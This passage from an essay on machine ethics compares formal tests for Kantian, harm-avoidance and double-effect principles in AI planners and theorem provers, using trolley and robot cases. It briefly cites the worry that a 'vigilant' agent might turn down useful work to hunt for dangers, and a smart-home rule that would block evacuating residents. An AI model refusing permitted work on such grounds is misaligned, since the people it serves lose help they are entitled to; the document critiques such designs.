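Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, criticizes Lindner and Bentzen's approach for relying on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The criticism is fair, since nearly all the verdicts above depend on entries in K that a person wrote by hand. Olson proposes a logic called FULL instead. It formalizes Kant's first formulation, which says to act only on a maxim that you could also will to be a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, had already formalized the same formulation, but Olson wanted to derive more of the test from principles of rational agency.

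Under FULL, the agent imagines willing both the maxim and a world in which everyone with the same purpose acts in the same way. Acting on the maxim is impermissible if the two together lead to a contradiction, which is usually that the action would no longer achieve its purpose. FULL does not require a list of who benefits.

In Olson's version of the false promise, Karli promises to repay Jan, without meaning to, in order to get money for travel. The proof uses three background facts:

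1. Somebody else also wants travel money.
2. A promise gets someone money only if the other person believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, nobody would believe Karli and she would get nothing. But her maxim depends on the promise working, so she wills a contradiction.

The third fact is too strong, however, because it implies that Karli's false promise alone would stop everyone believing promises. The contradiction then follows even if nobody copies her, so the proof doesn't need the universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives the occasional breach, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most" to express this.

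FULL also covers the duty to help others without a separate principle. Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so that she has more leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody would help anyone. But nobody can stay alive without some help, and Karli has to be alive to will anything. Olson classes this as a contradiction in the will, which creates a duty to help some people at some times. The duty not to make false promises is stricter because there the contradiction concerns the maxim's own purpose. Read literally, though, the formula Olson derives requires Karli to help someone in order to have time for leisure, which is a strange reason for helping.

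The two formalizations would probably give different verdicts on the flowers. If everyone who wanted to please a friend gave flowers to someone else, the friend would presumably still be pleased, so there is no obvious reason for FULL to forbid Bob's gift. FULL also depends on human judgement, because someone has to supply the background facts and describe the maxim properly. In Olson's example, FULL might permit a murder described as destroying "a collection of cells".

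### From actions to plans

Nobody seems to have extended Kant's rule from single actions to plans. Lindner and colleagues defined six principles for plans, but Kant's was not one of them. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) later presented a system that explains the ethics of a robot's plans, but it covered only a ban on bad actions, utilitarianism and a do-no-harm principle.

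An extension would first need to specify whom each fact affects. A planning model can give man=dead a value of −1, but it does not record that the man is the one who suffers. The program would then have to identify the people the plan uses. For Reading 1, it could delete a fact from the effects of some actions and check whether the plan still reaches its goal, which is how Lindner and colleagues already detect harmful means. Their principles cover only harms still present at the end of the plan, though, and Alice's pleasure in her flowers may have faded by then. The Kantian test would therefore have to include every fact that affects someone at any point in the plan, as well as actions that affect people directly.

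Treating someone as an end would be more restrictive for a plan than it is for a single action. In Lindner and Bentzen's models, the passenger can add the taxi driver's earnings to a list of goals without changing anything else. But a plan has to achieve all of its goals, so if driver=paid is one of them, a sequence of actions in which the passenger runs off without paying no longer counts as a plan.

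The meritorious principle would be harder to transfer. All plans for the same planning task share the same goals, so they benefit the same number of people through those goals, and the principle would never give a reason to choose one plan over another. A program would have to compare tasks with different goals, and someone would first have to decide which goals to allow.

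## Testing whether a plan causes harm

HERA's do-no-harm principle forbids any action that is a but-for cause of something bad. A plan is harder to judge, because it has many actions and a harm may depend on several of them together. Lindner and colleagues therefore have the program simulate the plan repeatedly, each time leaving out a different combination of actions, until it has tried them all. If any of these omissions prevents a harm that is present at the end of the full plan, the plan is impermissible.

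### Leaving out actions

The test has five steps:

1. Run the whole plan, with its exogenous events, and list every fact in the final state whose moral value is below zero.
2. Choose some of the plan's actions, from a single one up to all of them, and put the empty action in place of each.
3. Run the altered plan from the initial state, skipping any action whose precondition no longer holds.
4. Look for each listed harm in the new final state. If any of them is missing, the plan fails.
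5. Otherwise, try another combination. The plan passes if no combination removes a harm.

The altered plan doesn't have to reach the goal, so a plan can fail the test even if the goal can't be reached without the harm. A robot's plan to smash a glass cabinet to fetch a sick man's medicine fails, because the glass would stay whole if the robot did nothing. Neither the man's recovery nor the size of the harm changes the result, as long as the harm's value is below zero.

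Timing matters when the world also changes by itself. In an earlier version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues described deleting actions from the plan. This could make later actions happen earlier, so that a bystander might pull a lever before the tram arrives instead of after it has passed. Replacing the action with an empty one keeps everything else at its original time.

Skipping an impossible action causes a similar problem. The formal definition leaves the state unchanged when the program skips an action, which, read literally, also cancels any exogenous event due at that step. Suppose a bystander has to unlock the lever before pulling it. If the program leaves out the unlocking, the pull becomes impossible, and the tram would stand still for a step. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) turned the definition into an algorithm and fixed this by treating an impossible action as an empty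 one, so the tram keeps moving.

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, use nearly the same method to find causes in a record of past actions. In their example, a robot picks up a fragile object and drops it. When the pickup is removed, the robot can't drop the object, so the program also filters out the drop and the object stays whole. Liu and Belle remove only an opening stretch of the record, while Lindner and colleagues remove actions from anywhere in the plan.

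As with the two lamps in a lit room, leaving out one action at a time is not always enough to show that a plan causes harm. Suppose a cleaning robot has to air a flat where a cat lives, and it plans to open the door and then the window. Just after that, an exogenous event sets cat=lost, which has a value of −1, if either is open.

| Actions left out | What is open | The cat at the end |
|---|---|---|
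| none | door and window | lost |
| open the door | window | lost |
| open the window | door | lost |
| both | nothing | at home |

A program that tried only single deletions would pass the plan. The plan fails the full test, which also tries deletions in combination, because the harm disappears in the last row.

In the switch case, the only action to leave out is pulling the lever. With the pull, the final state contains man=dead. Without it, the tram goes to the right and the man lives, so pulling the lever fails the test. If the bystander does nothing, the final state contains men=dead, but doing nothing passes because there is no action whose removal would prevent the harm. Doing nothing isn't strictly a plan, since it doesn't reach the goal of saving the five, but Lindner and colleagues apply the test to it anyway.

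Doing nothing always passes, whatever happens as a result, so an agent always has at least one permissible option, but that option can be terrible. The principle also forbids the shove from the footbridge for the same reason as the pull, so it can't explain why most people judge the two cases differently.

### Forbidding avoidable harm

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Lindner and colleagues model the second half with a stricter rule, which they call the Asimovian principle. Under this rule, a plan is permissible only if no alternative plan would have avoided any of the harms in its final state.

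The program now has to check actions the agent never planned to take. In the switch case, doing nothing fails the test because pulling the lever would have saved the five, and pulling fails because doing nothing would have saved the one. "Alternative plan" must therefore mean any sequence of actions, including those that don't reach the goal. If it meant only sequences that reach the goal, pulling would pass, since doing nothing doesn't save the five.

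Every plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes do-no-harm. If the final state contains no harm, the plan passes do-no-harm. If the final state contains a harm, passing the Asimovian test means that no other sequence of actions avoids it. Those other sequences include every shortened version of the plan, so no shortened version avoids the harm, which is what do-no-harm requires.

The proof depends on Benninger's reading of skipping. If a skipped action could also stop the tram, a shortened plan might avoid a harm that no real sequence of actions could prevent. The original plan would then pass the Asimovian test but fail do-no-harm. Passing do-no-harm does not imply passing the Asimovian test, since doing nothing in the switch case passes the first and fails the second.

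The Asimovian principle works well when one course of action avoids every avoidable harm, because it then rules out any course that doesn't. When avoiding one harm means accepting another, it forbids every course of action. The principle applies to each harm separately, without comparing their severity, so this happens even when one harm is trivial and the other is catastrophic.

A duty to prevent harm also creates practical problems. In *The First Law of Robotics*, an early proposal for making planning programs safe, Weld and Etzioni (1994) called this duty "vigilance" and largely left it for future research. They pointed out that an agent without complete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. They also expected users to find a vigilant program extremely annoying.

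### Harm that is healed or reinstated

Under both principles, only harm in the final state counts, so a plan may hurt someone if it repairs the damage before the end. For example, do-no-harm permits a robot to knock a guard unconscious, walk past him and then revive him. Benninger found it "not very intuitive" to permit temporary harm and suggested forbidding it, partly because a planner could then discard a harmful plan as soon as the harm appeared. A modeller can also forbid temporary harm by adding the facts that record repaired harms.

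A blanket ban would go too far, though. A surgeon's incision is also a harm that the plan causes and later heals.

In the opposite case, the plan removes a harm that exists at the start and then brings it back. Suppose a nurse loosens a painful brace, changes the dressing under it and tightens the brace again. The patient is in pain at the end, as at the start. But if the program leaves out only the tightening, the patient ends up without pain, so the plan fails the test. Lindner and colleagues accept that the patient is no worse off than at the start. They justify the verdict on the grounds that the first action puts the agent in a better state, which a later action then makes worse.

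That reasoning is convincing for a lifeguard who pulls a drowning man out of the water and throws him back in, but much less so for the nurse, who had a good reason to tighten the brace. The test can't distinguish the two cases, because it ignores reasons and both plans have the same structure.

Weld and Etzioni dealt with both cases differently. One of their examples is a program that someone tells to bring disk use below 90%, and which does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of rule, each applied to a condition C that the user wants to protect:

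- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C holds at the start, it must still hold after every action. This rule overrides the user's orders.
- **restore(C)**: if C holds at the start, it must hold again at the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

A dont-disturb rule could require every file to either still exist or have a copy on tape. A planner that needs to free up space then has to copy a file to tape before deleting it, or find the space another way. The restore rule covers tidying up, such as closing drawers and recompressing files after use.

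| | Do-no-harm | dont-disturb | restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caused, later healed | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Harm healed, then reinstated | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

Both of Weld and Etzioni's rules count the nurse as safe because freedom from pain did not hold at the start, so there was nothing to protect. Unfortunately, they also count the lifeguard as safe. They handle temporary harm better than a single rule would, since the user can protect files at every moment and drawers only at the end.

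Neither rule needs a counterfactual, because the program only compares later states with the first one. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent is the only source of change, so any new harm must be its doing. A moving tram breaks that assumption. If the later states include what the tram does, someone who was alive at the start dies whether or not the bystander pulls the lever, so dont-disturb forbids both options. If the program considers only the agent's own effects, pulling the lever changes only the lever's position, so dont-disturb allows it.

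Do-no-harm can distinguish what the agent causes from what the tram causes, but it sometimes attributes a harm to the agent that would have happened anyway. Benninger tested his planner on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. In one puzzle, a crate is already on a railway track and a train is due at time 3. The player's plan is to step right twice and push a different crate up to the goal. The train then crashes, as it would have if the player had stood still.

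Without the first step, the player is one square further left when pushing up, so the push moves the crate off the track and the train gets through. The test therefore counts the crash as avoidable and forbids the original plan.

In the first version of Benninger's model, however, the plan passed. Each action named its squares, as in "move from square A to square B". Without the first step, the player was on the wrong square for every later action, so the program skipped them all and the crash still happened. Benninger regarded this as an error and rewrote the actions as "move right" and "push up". But the first verdict is at least as defensible, because the player didn't put the crate on the track and the shortened plan saves the train only by luck. In any case, a verdict about harm shouldn't depend on how the moves are worded.

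### Comparing the outcome with a default

Leaving out combinations of actions detects redundant causes only when all of them are the agent's own actions. Suppose the cleaning robot opens just the window, and the landlord is about to open the door anyway. The cat gets lost whether or not the robot acts, so the plan passes the test.

The same gap appears in a case from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). A military drone bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. Without the bombing, the refugees would still be dead at the end, so the do-no-harm principle permits it, even though most people would say that the drone harmed them.

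A simpler test does catch this case. Krarup and colleagues count a harm as caused if it is present at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect, so no reruns are needed. The bombing has the deaths as an effect, so it fails the test. But the test works for the trolley switch only because they wrote the one man's death directly into the effects of pulling the lever. In Lindner and colleagues' model, the pull only moves the lever and the tram kills the man, so the simpler test would permit the pull.

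Beckers and colleagues' definition handles both cases. It applies to one person at a time and uses a number for how good each outcome is for that person, from 0 to 1, plus a default value for comparison. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for them than the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a broader meaning here than in the but-for test, because the program may hold other variables at their actual values while it changes the event. In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees, who were already dead. If the program holds that fact fixed and removes the bombing, the refugees live. The bombing therefore caused their deaths, and it harmed them if the default is being alive.

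The two approaches also treat lesser harms differently. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse. They assign a value of 0.5 to the actual outcome, 0 to the collision and 1 to no injury. If we remove the swerve but hold fixed that Bob's car did not hit the other one, he is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. Beckers and colleagues add a category of "strict harm", which excludes cases where the alternative would really have led to something worse. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, the swerve is not strict harm, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

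Bob claims that he could have avoided any injury if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, the swerve counts as strict harm. The do-no-harm principle doesn't cover his complaint because it only involves leaving actions out of the plan. The Asimovian principle covers it if the modeller lists the alert among the available actions.

Whether the swerve passes do-no-harm depends on how the modeller records injuries. Suppose one variable has the values unhurt, hurt and badly hurt. The plan ends with bob=hurt, but without the swerve the result would be bob=badlyHurt. The plan fails because bob=hurt would be false without the swerve, even though Bob would then be worse off. If the modeller instead uses one variable for any injury and another for severe injury, the first is true with or without the swerve, so the swerve passes.

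The default makes the biggest difference when someone fails to act. Beckers and colleagues consider a diner who leaves no tip. The diner harms the waiter in the United States, where the default is to tip, but not in a country where tips are unusual and the default is no tip. The do-no-harm principle always permits leaving no tip, because no action of the diner's took the money away. If the modeller marks the missing tip as bad, the Asimovian principle forbids leaving without tipping in either country.

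In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues also measure the amount of harm. They subtract the value of the actual outcome from the value of the default or the alternative, whichever is lower. If a customary 20% tip sets the default at 0.2, a diner who could have left 50% but leaves nothing causes a harm of 0.2, not 0.5.

In the switch case, if the default for everyone is to stay alive, pulling the lever harms the one man and refraining harms the five. This resembles the Asimovian result, but Beckers and colleagues only define harm and don't conclude that both options are wrong.

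*Counterfactual Harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead of a default value. Do-no-harm is similar, with doing nothing as the default action. Beckers and colleagues object that following the clinical guidelines may be a doctor's default action, in which case a doctor who follows them can't count as harming a patient who has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. This objection doesn't apply to do-no-harm, because the patient would have had no reaction if the doctor had prescribed nothing. Richens and colleagues reply that, for single actions and outcomes, strict harm is essentially their own measure applied to every possible default action, with a cut-off at the default value.

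Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They consider this an advantage, because people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can express their disagreement by choosing different defaults. In Lindner and colleagues' approach, the modeller makes a similar choice when deciding which facts have negative values. If waiter=untipped has a value of 0, even the Asimovian principle permits leaving without a tip.

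## Testing whether a plan uses harm as a means

The do-no-harm principle forbids both pulling the lever and pushing the man off the footbridge. To separate the two cases, a program has to keep the action in the plan and check whether the goal depends on the harm. HERA does this for single actions by setting a consequence to false while the action stays true. For plans, Lindner and colleagues delete one fact from the effects of some actions and run the plan again.

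### Deleting an effect

An earlier test relied on the order of events. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) counted one effect as a means to another if the first was a precondition of some action and the second was an effect of a later action. Lindner and colleagues tried this test on a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob and after him Alice. The robot can serve only people who want tea. Bob's wish is a precondition for serving him, and Alice's having tea is an effect of the next action, so the test wrongly counts Bob's wish as a means to Alice's tea. If the program instead deletes Bob's wish from the effects of the announcement and reruns the plan, the robot skips Bob but still serves Alice.

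The new definition uses this kind of rerun. A fact m is a means to a goal fact g if both of these hold:

1. At the end of the plan, g is true.
2. For some set of the plan's actions, deleting m from their effects and rerunning the plan leads to a final state in which g is false.

The actions keep all their other effects. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle then forbids a plan if any fact with a negative value in its final state is a means to one of its goals.

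The program has to try different sets of actions because a plan can produce the same fact more than once. Lindner and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the goal is to make an object visible, and the agent switches on an electric light and lights a candle, each of which illuminates the room. In the second, a lamp is off at the start and the goal is for it to be off at the end. The agent presses a toggle switch twice, and each press triggers an exogenous event that switches the lamp on or off and resets the switch.

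| Effect deleted from | Object (light and candle) | Lamp (toggle switch) |
|---|---|---|
| neither action | visible | off |
| the first action | visible | on |
| the second action | visible | on |
| both actions | not visible | off |

Deleting one effect at a time would wrongly imply that illuminating the room was not a means to seeing the object. A test that always deleted every occurrence of an effect would give the right answer for the candle but the wrong one for the toggle switch, where the goal fails only if exactly one press has no effect.

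Lindner and colleagues show that the do-no-instrumental-harm principle can forbid a plan that do-no-harm permits, even though it seems to forbid only some of the harms that a plan causes. The following story illustrates their abstract counterexample. A robot has one action, which floods a cellar and switches on a flood-warning lamp. An inspector then approves the lamp if it is on and the cellar is flooded, or if it is off and the cellar is dry. Straight after the inspection, a storm floods the cellar whatever the robot has done. The goal is approval, and the flood has a value of −1.

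| Run | At the inspection | Approved | Cellar at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| full plan | lamp on, cellar flooded | yes | flooded |
| action left out | lamp off, cellar dry | yes | flooded |
| flood deleted from the action | lamp on, cellar dry | no | flooded |

The plan passes do-no-harm because the cellar ends up flooded even without the robot's action. It fails the deletion test because, with the lamp already on, the approval depends on the flood. Leaving out an action removes all its effects, while the deletion test removes one and keeps the rest, so neither test is simply a weaker form of the other. Failing the plan is a little harsh, since the robot would have got its approval by doing nothing, but it did get that approval by flooding the cellar.

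### The double-effect principle for plans

Lindner and colleagues build this test into a five-condition principle. A plan is permissible under double effect if:

1. No action in the plan has a value below zero.
2. At least one goal fact has a value above zero.
3. No goal fact has a value below zero.
4. The plan satisfies the do-no-instrumental-harm principle.
5. The values of all the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

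With their models of the two trolley cases, the results are as follows.

| Condition | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bad action | met (0) | violated (−1) |
| 2. A good goal | met (men=alive, 5) | met (men=alive, 5) |
| 3. No bad goal | met | met |
| 4. No harm as a means | met | violated |
| 5. Total above zero | met (4) | met (4) |

To test the plan of pushing the man, the program deletes man=deadOnTrack and reruns the plan. The man is still on the bridge when the tram comes, so the tram kills the five and the goal fails. His death is therefore a means to the goal. A robot could give two separate reasons for refusing to push him, that pushing is bad and that the plan uses his death as a means.

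Pulling the lever easily passes condition 4. The pull only moves the lever, and the tram causes the death, so there is no death for the program to delete from the pull's effects. The pull also passes in the model by Krarup and colleagues, where the death is an effect of the pull itself, because the five still survive when the program deletes the death.

In the plan version, condition 5 adds up the value of everything in the final state, whereas HERA counts only what the action causes. This can make double effect forbid a harmless rescue. Suppose a robot reaches a collapsed building where ten people have already died and one is still alive. If each death counts −1 and each survivor 1, a plan to dig out the survivor ends at −9 and is forbidden. A modeller can avoid this by leaving out the ten earlier deaths, but then the verdict depends on which unrelated facts the model includes. Unrelated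 good facts can also make a harmful plan look acceptable.

The test also fails to catch pointless harm. Suppose the footbridge case is the same except that a fallen tree on the track is big enough to stop the tram, and the agent pushes the man anyway. If the program deletes his death, the tree stops the tram and the five still live, so his death no longer counts as a means and condition 4 permits the push. Only the negative value of pushing still rules it out, because the five conditions omit the traditional duty to choose a harmless way when there is one. Michael Walzer argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that agents must also accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to minimize the harm.

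The fourth condition forbids a plan if harm brings about one of its goals, while HERA's version forbids harm that brings about anything good, wanted or not. Under the plan version, the bystander may therefore throw the switch even if surgeons later use the dead man's organs to save a stranger, which HERA's wording forbade. The plan version is stricter about neutral goals. If a robot hurts someone in order to deliver a parcel, and the delivery is a goal with a value of 0, condition 4 forbids the plan but HERA's condition does not, since nothing good came from the harm. The plan version assumes that the list of goals is a fair record of what the agent intends.

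### Separating the fall from the death

The verdict on the footbridge depends on how the modeller describes the push. Lindner and colleagues represent the man's fall and his death as one fact. Someone could just as reasonably use one variable for where he is and another for whether he is alive:

- push: place:=track and man:=dead
- advance: if place=bridge, then men:=dead

Now the program deletes man=dead but keeps place=track. In the rerun, the man lands in front of the tram alive and stops it, and the five survive, so his death counts as a side effect. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle therefore permits the push, and double effect forbids it only because pushing was assigned a value of −1. If pushing had a value of 0, as pulling the lever does, the plan would pass all five conditions with a total of 4.

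This is Foot's problem of closeness, which philosophers have argued about mostly through wartime cases. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber, who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering, only needs them to seem dead. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* replies that killing the civilians is how the bomber makes them seem dead, so the killing is still a means. A planning model can support either view, depending on how it represents the appearance of death. If an exogenous event makes the civilians look dead because they are dead, deleting the deaths also removes the appearance, and the plan fails. If the modeller lists death and the appearance of death as two effects of the bombing, deleting the deaths leaves the appearance in place, and the plan passes.

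Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, accepts the reply to Bennett but gives a harder case. A truthful magnate promises to save a million lives through famine relief if you go into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see, which is the zookeeper. You needed a dead mammal, and it made no difference to you that this one was human. Pruss proposes judging what a plan accomplishes instead of what the agent intends. The mammal's death and the zookeeper's death are the same event, so whoever accomplishes one accomplishes the other.

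A program could apply this idea by always deleting facts together when they describe the same event. That would handle the zookeeper case but probably not the footbridge case. Pruss insists that an effect is always a different event from its cause, and the man's death is an effect of the tram hitting him. He can't easily give up this distinction, because he uses it to defend bombing a military target when civilians nearby will die. The program would detect that the push uses harm as a means only if the modeller also gave the collision a negative value.

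Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, examines a series of other repairs and rejects them all. Under some of them, a person who intends something closely enough connected to a harm thereby intends the harm. A planner would apply this idea by merging the intended fact with the harmful one, for example whenever the harm would follow in any realistic variation of the case. A man who lands in front of a speeding tram will realistically die, so place=track and man=dead become one fact again and the push fails the test.

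Markoč objects that the man on the side track is trapped, so turning the trolley towards him kills him just as reliably. The same problem would arise if the program merged lever=left and man=dead into one fact. Deleting that fact would leave the lever pointing at the five, so the rescue would depend on a "harm" and double effect would forbid pulling the lever as well.

FitzPatrick's proposal, as Markoč presents it, tries to avoid this by considering only what happens under normal conditions. A trolley normally kills the people it hits, but side tracks are normally empty. Markoč replies that the trapped man is an essential feature of the case. If we may ignore him, we may also imagine that the man from the bridge lands harmlessly on a switch that stops the trolley.

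Another repair is to grant that the agent may not intend the death, and to object instead to how the agent involves the victim. Warren Quinn's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers cases where an agent deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose and they are harmed at least partly because of that involvement, even if the harm itself isn't useful. This seems the most promising repair for a planner. The program would look for a fact about a person that is a means to a goal, then check whether deleting that fact would also have spared the person. In a model where the tram kills anyone on the track, place=track meets both conditions, so the push fails the test. Pulling the lever passes because nothing about the man on the side track helps the five.

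As with Kant's rule, the program would need information about whom each fact concerns. The test could also be too strict, since a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades involves himself in this way. Quinn proposed only that this sort of harm needs a larger benefit to justify it, not that it is always forbidden, so a program would need a rule for how much larger the benefit must be. Markoč doubts that the distinction has any moral basis. He argues that if the man on the bridge may refuse to be sacrificed for the five, so may the man on the side track, even though his body isn't needed to save them.

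The dispute is unresolved. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, tries to answer the objection but grants that a criterion of closeness is extremely difficult to specify. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* concludes that the strongest version of the objection may be a dilemma that nobody has solved.

Some cases would remain difficult even with a perfect criterion. In one case Markoč discusses, the agent pushes the man onto a switch on the bridge, and his weight makes the trolley stop just before it reaches the five. He then falls off the bridge, and the trolley hits and kills him before it stops. Here a program could treat the fall and the death as a single fact and still find no harmful means, because the switch stops the trolley whether he falls or not. Yet pushing him seems as bad as before. Markoč suggests that people may have a strong claim not to be thrown off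 bridges, whether or not their deaths are useful. If so, Lindner and colleagues had already explained why pushing is wrong when they gave it a value of −1, and the causal test adds nothing to that explanation.

### The loop case

Thomson's loop case, in which the side track leads back to the five and the man's body stops the tram, exposes a different weakness. The case can be modeled by adding one exogenous event, return, to the switch model at time 3. If the tram is on the left track and the man is still alive, return kills the five, because nothing has stopped the tram.

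When the bystander pulls the lever, the tram kills the man at time 2 and the five survive, for a total of 4. In this model, his death saves them, because if `advance` no longer had the effect `man=dead`, he would be alive at time 3 and the five would die.

But the definition that Lindner and colleagues published in 2019 deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, since a plan contains no others. The bystander's only action moves a lever, so the definition, read literally, never deletes the man's death, and double effect permits the pull just as it did without the loop.

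Lindner and colleagues may not have meant this. The preliminary definition in their 2018 workshop paper covers the effects of "an endogenous or exogenous action", which would include the tram's, but the formal definition refers only to actions in the plan. The abstract of the 2020 journal version, reproduced in *Felix Lindner Publications*, mentions no change on this point.

Thomson would have liked the literal verdict, because it treats the loop case like the ordinary switch case, but the result is lucky. Suppose a hospital robot puts poison in a healthy man's tea. At time 1 he drinks it and dies, and at time 2 surgeons use his organs to cure five patients, which is the robot's goal. Both steps are exogenous events. If pouring the poison has a value of 0, the plan passes every condition, because the man's death is not an effect of any of the robot's actions. In practice, a modeller would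 probably mark the pouring as bad, but then condition 1 would again be what rules out the plan, although condition 4 was meant to do so.

If the program could also delete effects from exogenous events, it would catch the poisoning. It would also forbid pulling the lever in the loop case, at least in the model above. Here too the modeller could separate the man's body from his death, so that the return event kills the five only if no body is on the track.

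| Model of the loop | Delete from the agent's actions only | Delete from exogenous events too |
|---|---|---|
| death and stopping the tram are one fact | permitted | forbidden |
| death and body are separate facts | permitted | permitted |

Using separate facts permits the bystander to pull the lever under both definitions, but the same method would excuse the poisoner, who could say he needed only the organs. Frances Kamm once defended a doctrine of triple effect, which permits turning the trolley in the loop case for a different reason. It distinguishes acting because a harm will happen from intending that harm.

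### Harm that the plan undoes

Like the other principles for plans, do-no-instrumental-harm covers only harms in the final state, which sometimes gives a sensible answer. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) discusses a smart home that uses the single-action version of double effect and would not evacuate its residents after dark. Having the lights on has a value of −1 and the residents' safety has a value of 10. People can see only if the lights are on, so the light is a bad means to a good result, and the rule forbids switching it on, however great the danger. The plan version would permit the evacuation if a final step switched the lights off after everyone had left, because the final state would then contain no harm.

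The same final step can excuse much worse plans. Suppose a robot needs medicine from a locked cabinet to cure a patient, so it shuts the pharmacist in a storeroom until she tells it the code. It then cures the patient and releases the pharmacist. Her captivity was a means to the cure, but condition 4 doesn't apply to it because it is over by the end of the plan.

Recording the harm as a permanent fact works for the do-no-harm principle but not for this test. Suppose shutting the storeroom door makes two facts true, pharmacist=captive and wasCaptive=yes, and only the second is still true at the end, with a value of −1. When the program deletes wasCaptive=yes, the pharmacist is still captive and still gives up the code. Nothing in the plan depends on the permanent fact, so the plan passes, though its total is one point lower. For the test to forbid the plan, the modeller would have to make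 the pharmacist's decision depend on wasCaptive=yes instead of pharmacist=captive.

A simpler change would be to test every harm that occurs at any time during the plan. The program would then delete pharmacist=captive, find that the robot never gets the code, and forbid the plan. It would also forbid the evacuation again, along with a good deal of ordinary medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats two medical uses of harm as acceptable. A dentist probes a patient's teeth and asks where it hurts, causing brief pain as a means to finding the bad tooth, and a surgeon amputates a limb to save a life, causing permanent harm. The existing rule permits the dentist's action and forbids the surgeon's, if the model gives the missing limb a negative value. A rule that also covered temporary harm would forbid both. Neither rule depends on whether the person harmed is also the person helped.

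## Double effect in theorem provers and logic programs

The tests described so far rerun an action or a plan with something changed. Another approach is to describe the situation in a formal logic and have a program prove that an action satisfies the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did this in their paper with the order-of-events test for plans. Other researchers wrote logic programs, which consist of if-then rules, and disagreed about whether the rules need counterfactuals.

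### A logic for beliefs, intentions and duties

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core is the event calculus, a standard way to describe change in which events start and end facts, and a fact stays true until some event ends it. Their logic adds cognitive operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires or intends at a particular time, and deontic operators for what it ought to do in a particular situation. Operators can be nested, as in "Ann believes that Bob intends to push the man".

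These operators need special treatment because ordinary logic lets a program swap two names for the same thing. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary relation, the program can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the assumption that he doesn't. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that any action is permissible.

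Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by temporarily replacing each statement about a mental state or duty with a single symbol, so there is no name inside to swap. An ordinary prover then looks for a proof. If it finds none, ShadowProver applies the rules for beliefs, duties and so on, adds the results to its list of statements and tries again. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe this procedure for a small part of the logic in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*. They leave for later a proof that it finds all and only the correct conclusions.

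Under one of the special rules, an agent intends to fulfil a duty if it believes it is in a certain situation, believes it has the duty in that situation, and does have it. The robot's intentions in the trolley cases therefore come from a duty that the modellers wrote down, not from its actions.

### The four conditions and the missing fifth

An action satisfies the doctrine up to a time horizon H if it meets four conditions:

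- **F1**: the program cannot prove that the action is forbidden.
- **F2**: the program can prove that the action's net moral value is greater than a positive threshold γ.
- **F3**: the program can prove that the agent intends at least one good effect, and cannot prove that the agent intends a bad one.
- **F4**: the program can prove that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

For F2, the program subtracts the values of the facts that the action ends from the values of the facts that it starts, and sums the results over every time step until H. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger. This is true of F3 and F4, because the program then has to check later harms as well. But a longer horizon can make F2 easier to meet, since a small steady benefit will exceed any fixed threshold when summed over enough time steps.

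They also state a fifth condition, which they say earlier formal work had ignored. If the action has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. They leave this condition out of the formal version because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

*Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) filled the gap by splitting the condition in two. The agent must want to be in a situation that offers a permissible, harmless action, and must believe that in that situation it would not do what it is doing now. Proving the first part took about 0.8 seconds and the second about 8.4 seconds. The proofs start from axioms stating that agents outside a dilemma choose actions with only good effects, so the result is not very surprising.

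Their rule for counterfactuals also allows too many inferences. The program can prove "if A had been true, B would have been true" whenever some subset of the background statements is consistent with A and, together with A, implies B. Suppose the background contains three statements: John didn't go to the doctor, John is sick, and anyone who goes to the doctor gets well. The program can prove from the third statement alone that if John had gone, he would not be sick, and from the second alone that he would be. The rule needs to specify which facts to keep, as the planning tests do when they rerun a plan from its initial state.

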